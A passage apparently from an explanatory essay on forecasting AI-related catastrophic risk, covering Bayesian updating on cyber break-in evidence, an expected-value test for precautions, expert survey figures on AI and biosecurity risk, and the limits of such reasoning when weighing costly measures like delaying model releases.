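The choice of evidence matters just as much. Both examples point towards more attacks, but PHP2Shell is evidence against an increase, because only a few dozen break-ins are known even though millions of systems were unpatched. If that outcome was half as likely when break-ins are about to double as when they are not, including it lowers the claim's probability from 33% to 20%. Under most of these assumptions the claim is more likely to be false than true, but clearly more likely than the old record alone would suggest.

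### Small chances of very large losses

A forecast can be improbable and still justify precautions. On average, a precaution pays for itself if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster, r is the share of that chance the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance next year of an AI-driven attack that does $100 billion of damage, and that some precaution would halve it. The precaution is worth up to $500 million a year (0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion), even though in 99 years out of 100 the disaster would not have happened anyway.

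A 1% chance is not high compared with expert forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a probability of roughly 15% over about five years. However, many qualifying events would cause far less than $100 billion in damage, and only some would be cyber attacks.

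The same institute's work on biology gives a clearer case because it includes the effect of precautions. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of an epidemic, caused by people deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving virology laboratory problems. Even at 1.5%, a forecast of an epidemic in any particular year would almost certainly be wrong, but the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that two safeguards together, one of which involved screening customers and orders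 for suspicious requests, would bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

Averages can also understate the case for caution, because some victims can't recover. A break-in put DigiNotar out of business, so it couldn't make up the loss in later, quieter years.

This reasoning can justify any expense if the imagined loss is large enough. The estimate of p is also hard to check. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was not consistently related to views about catastrophic risks, so forecasters' short-term records can't settle whose estimate to use. And r may be close to zero, as it probably was for much of the money spent on Y2K. The case for precautions that are cheap, or that also prevent ordinary harm, depends least on these guesses. Two-factor authentication and faster updates are cheap and would also stop many attacks that have nothing to do with AI. Delaying a model's release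 for years would be much more expensive, so the case for it requires better evidence about the size of the danger and how much the delay would reduce it.
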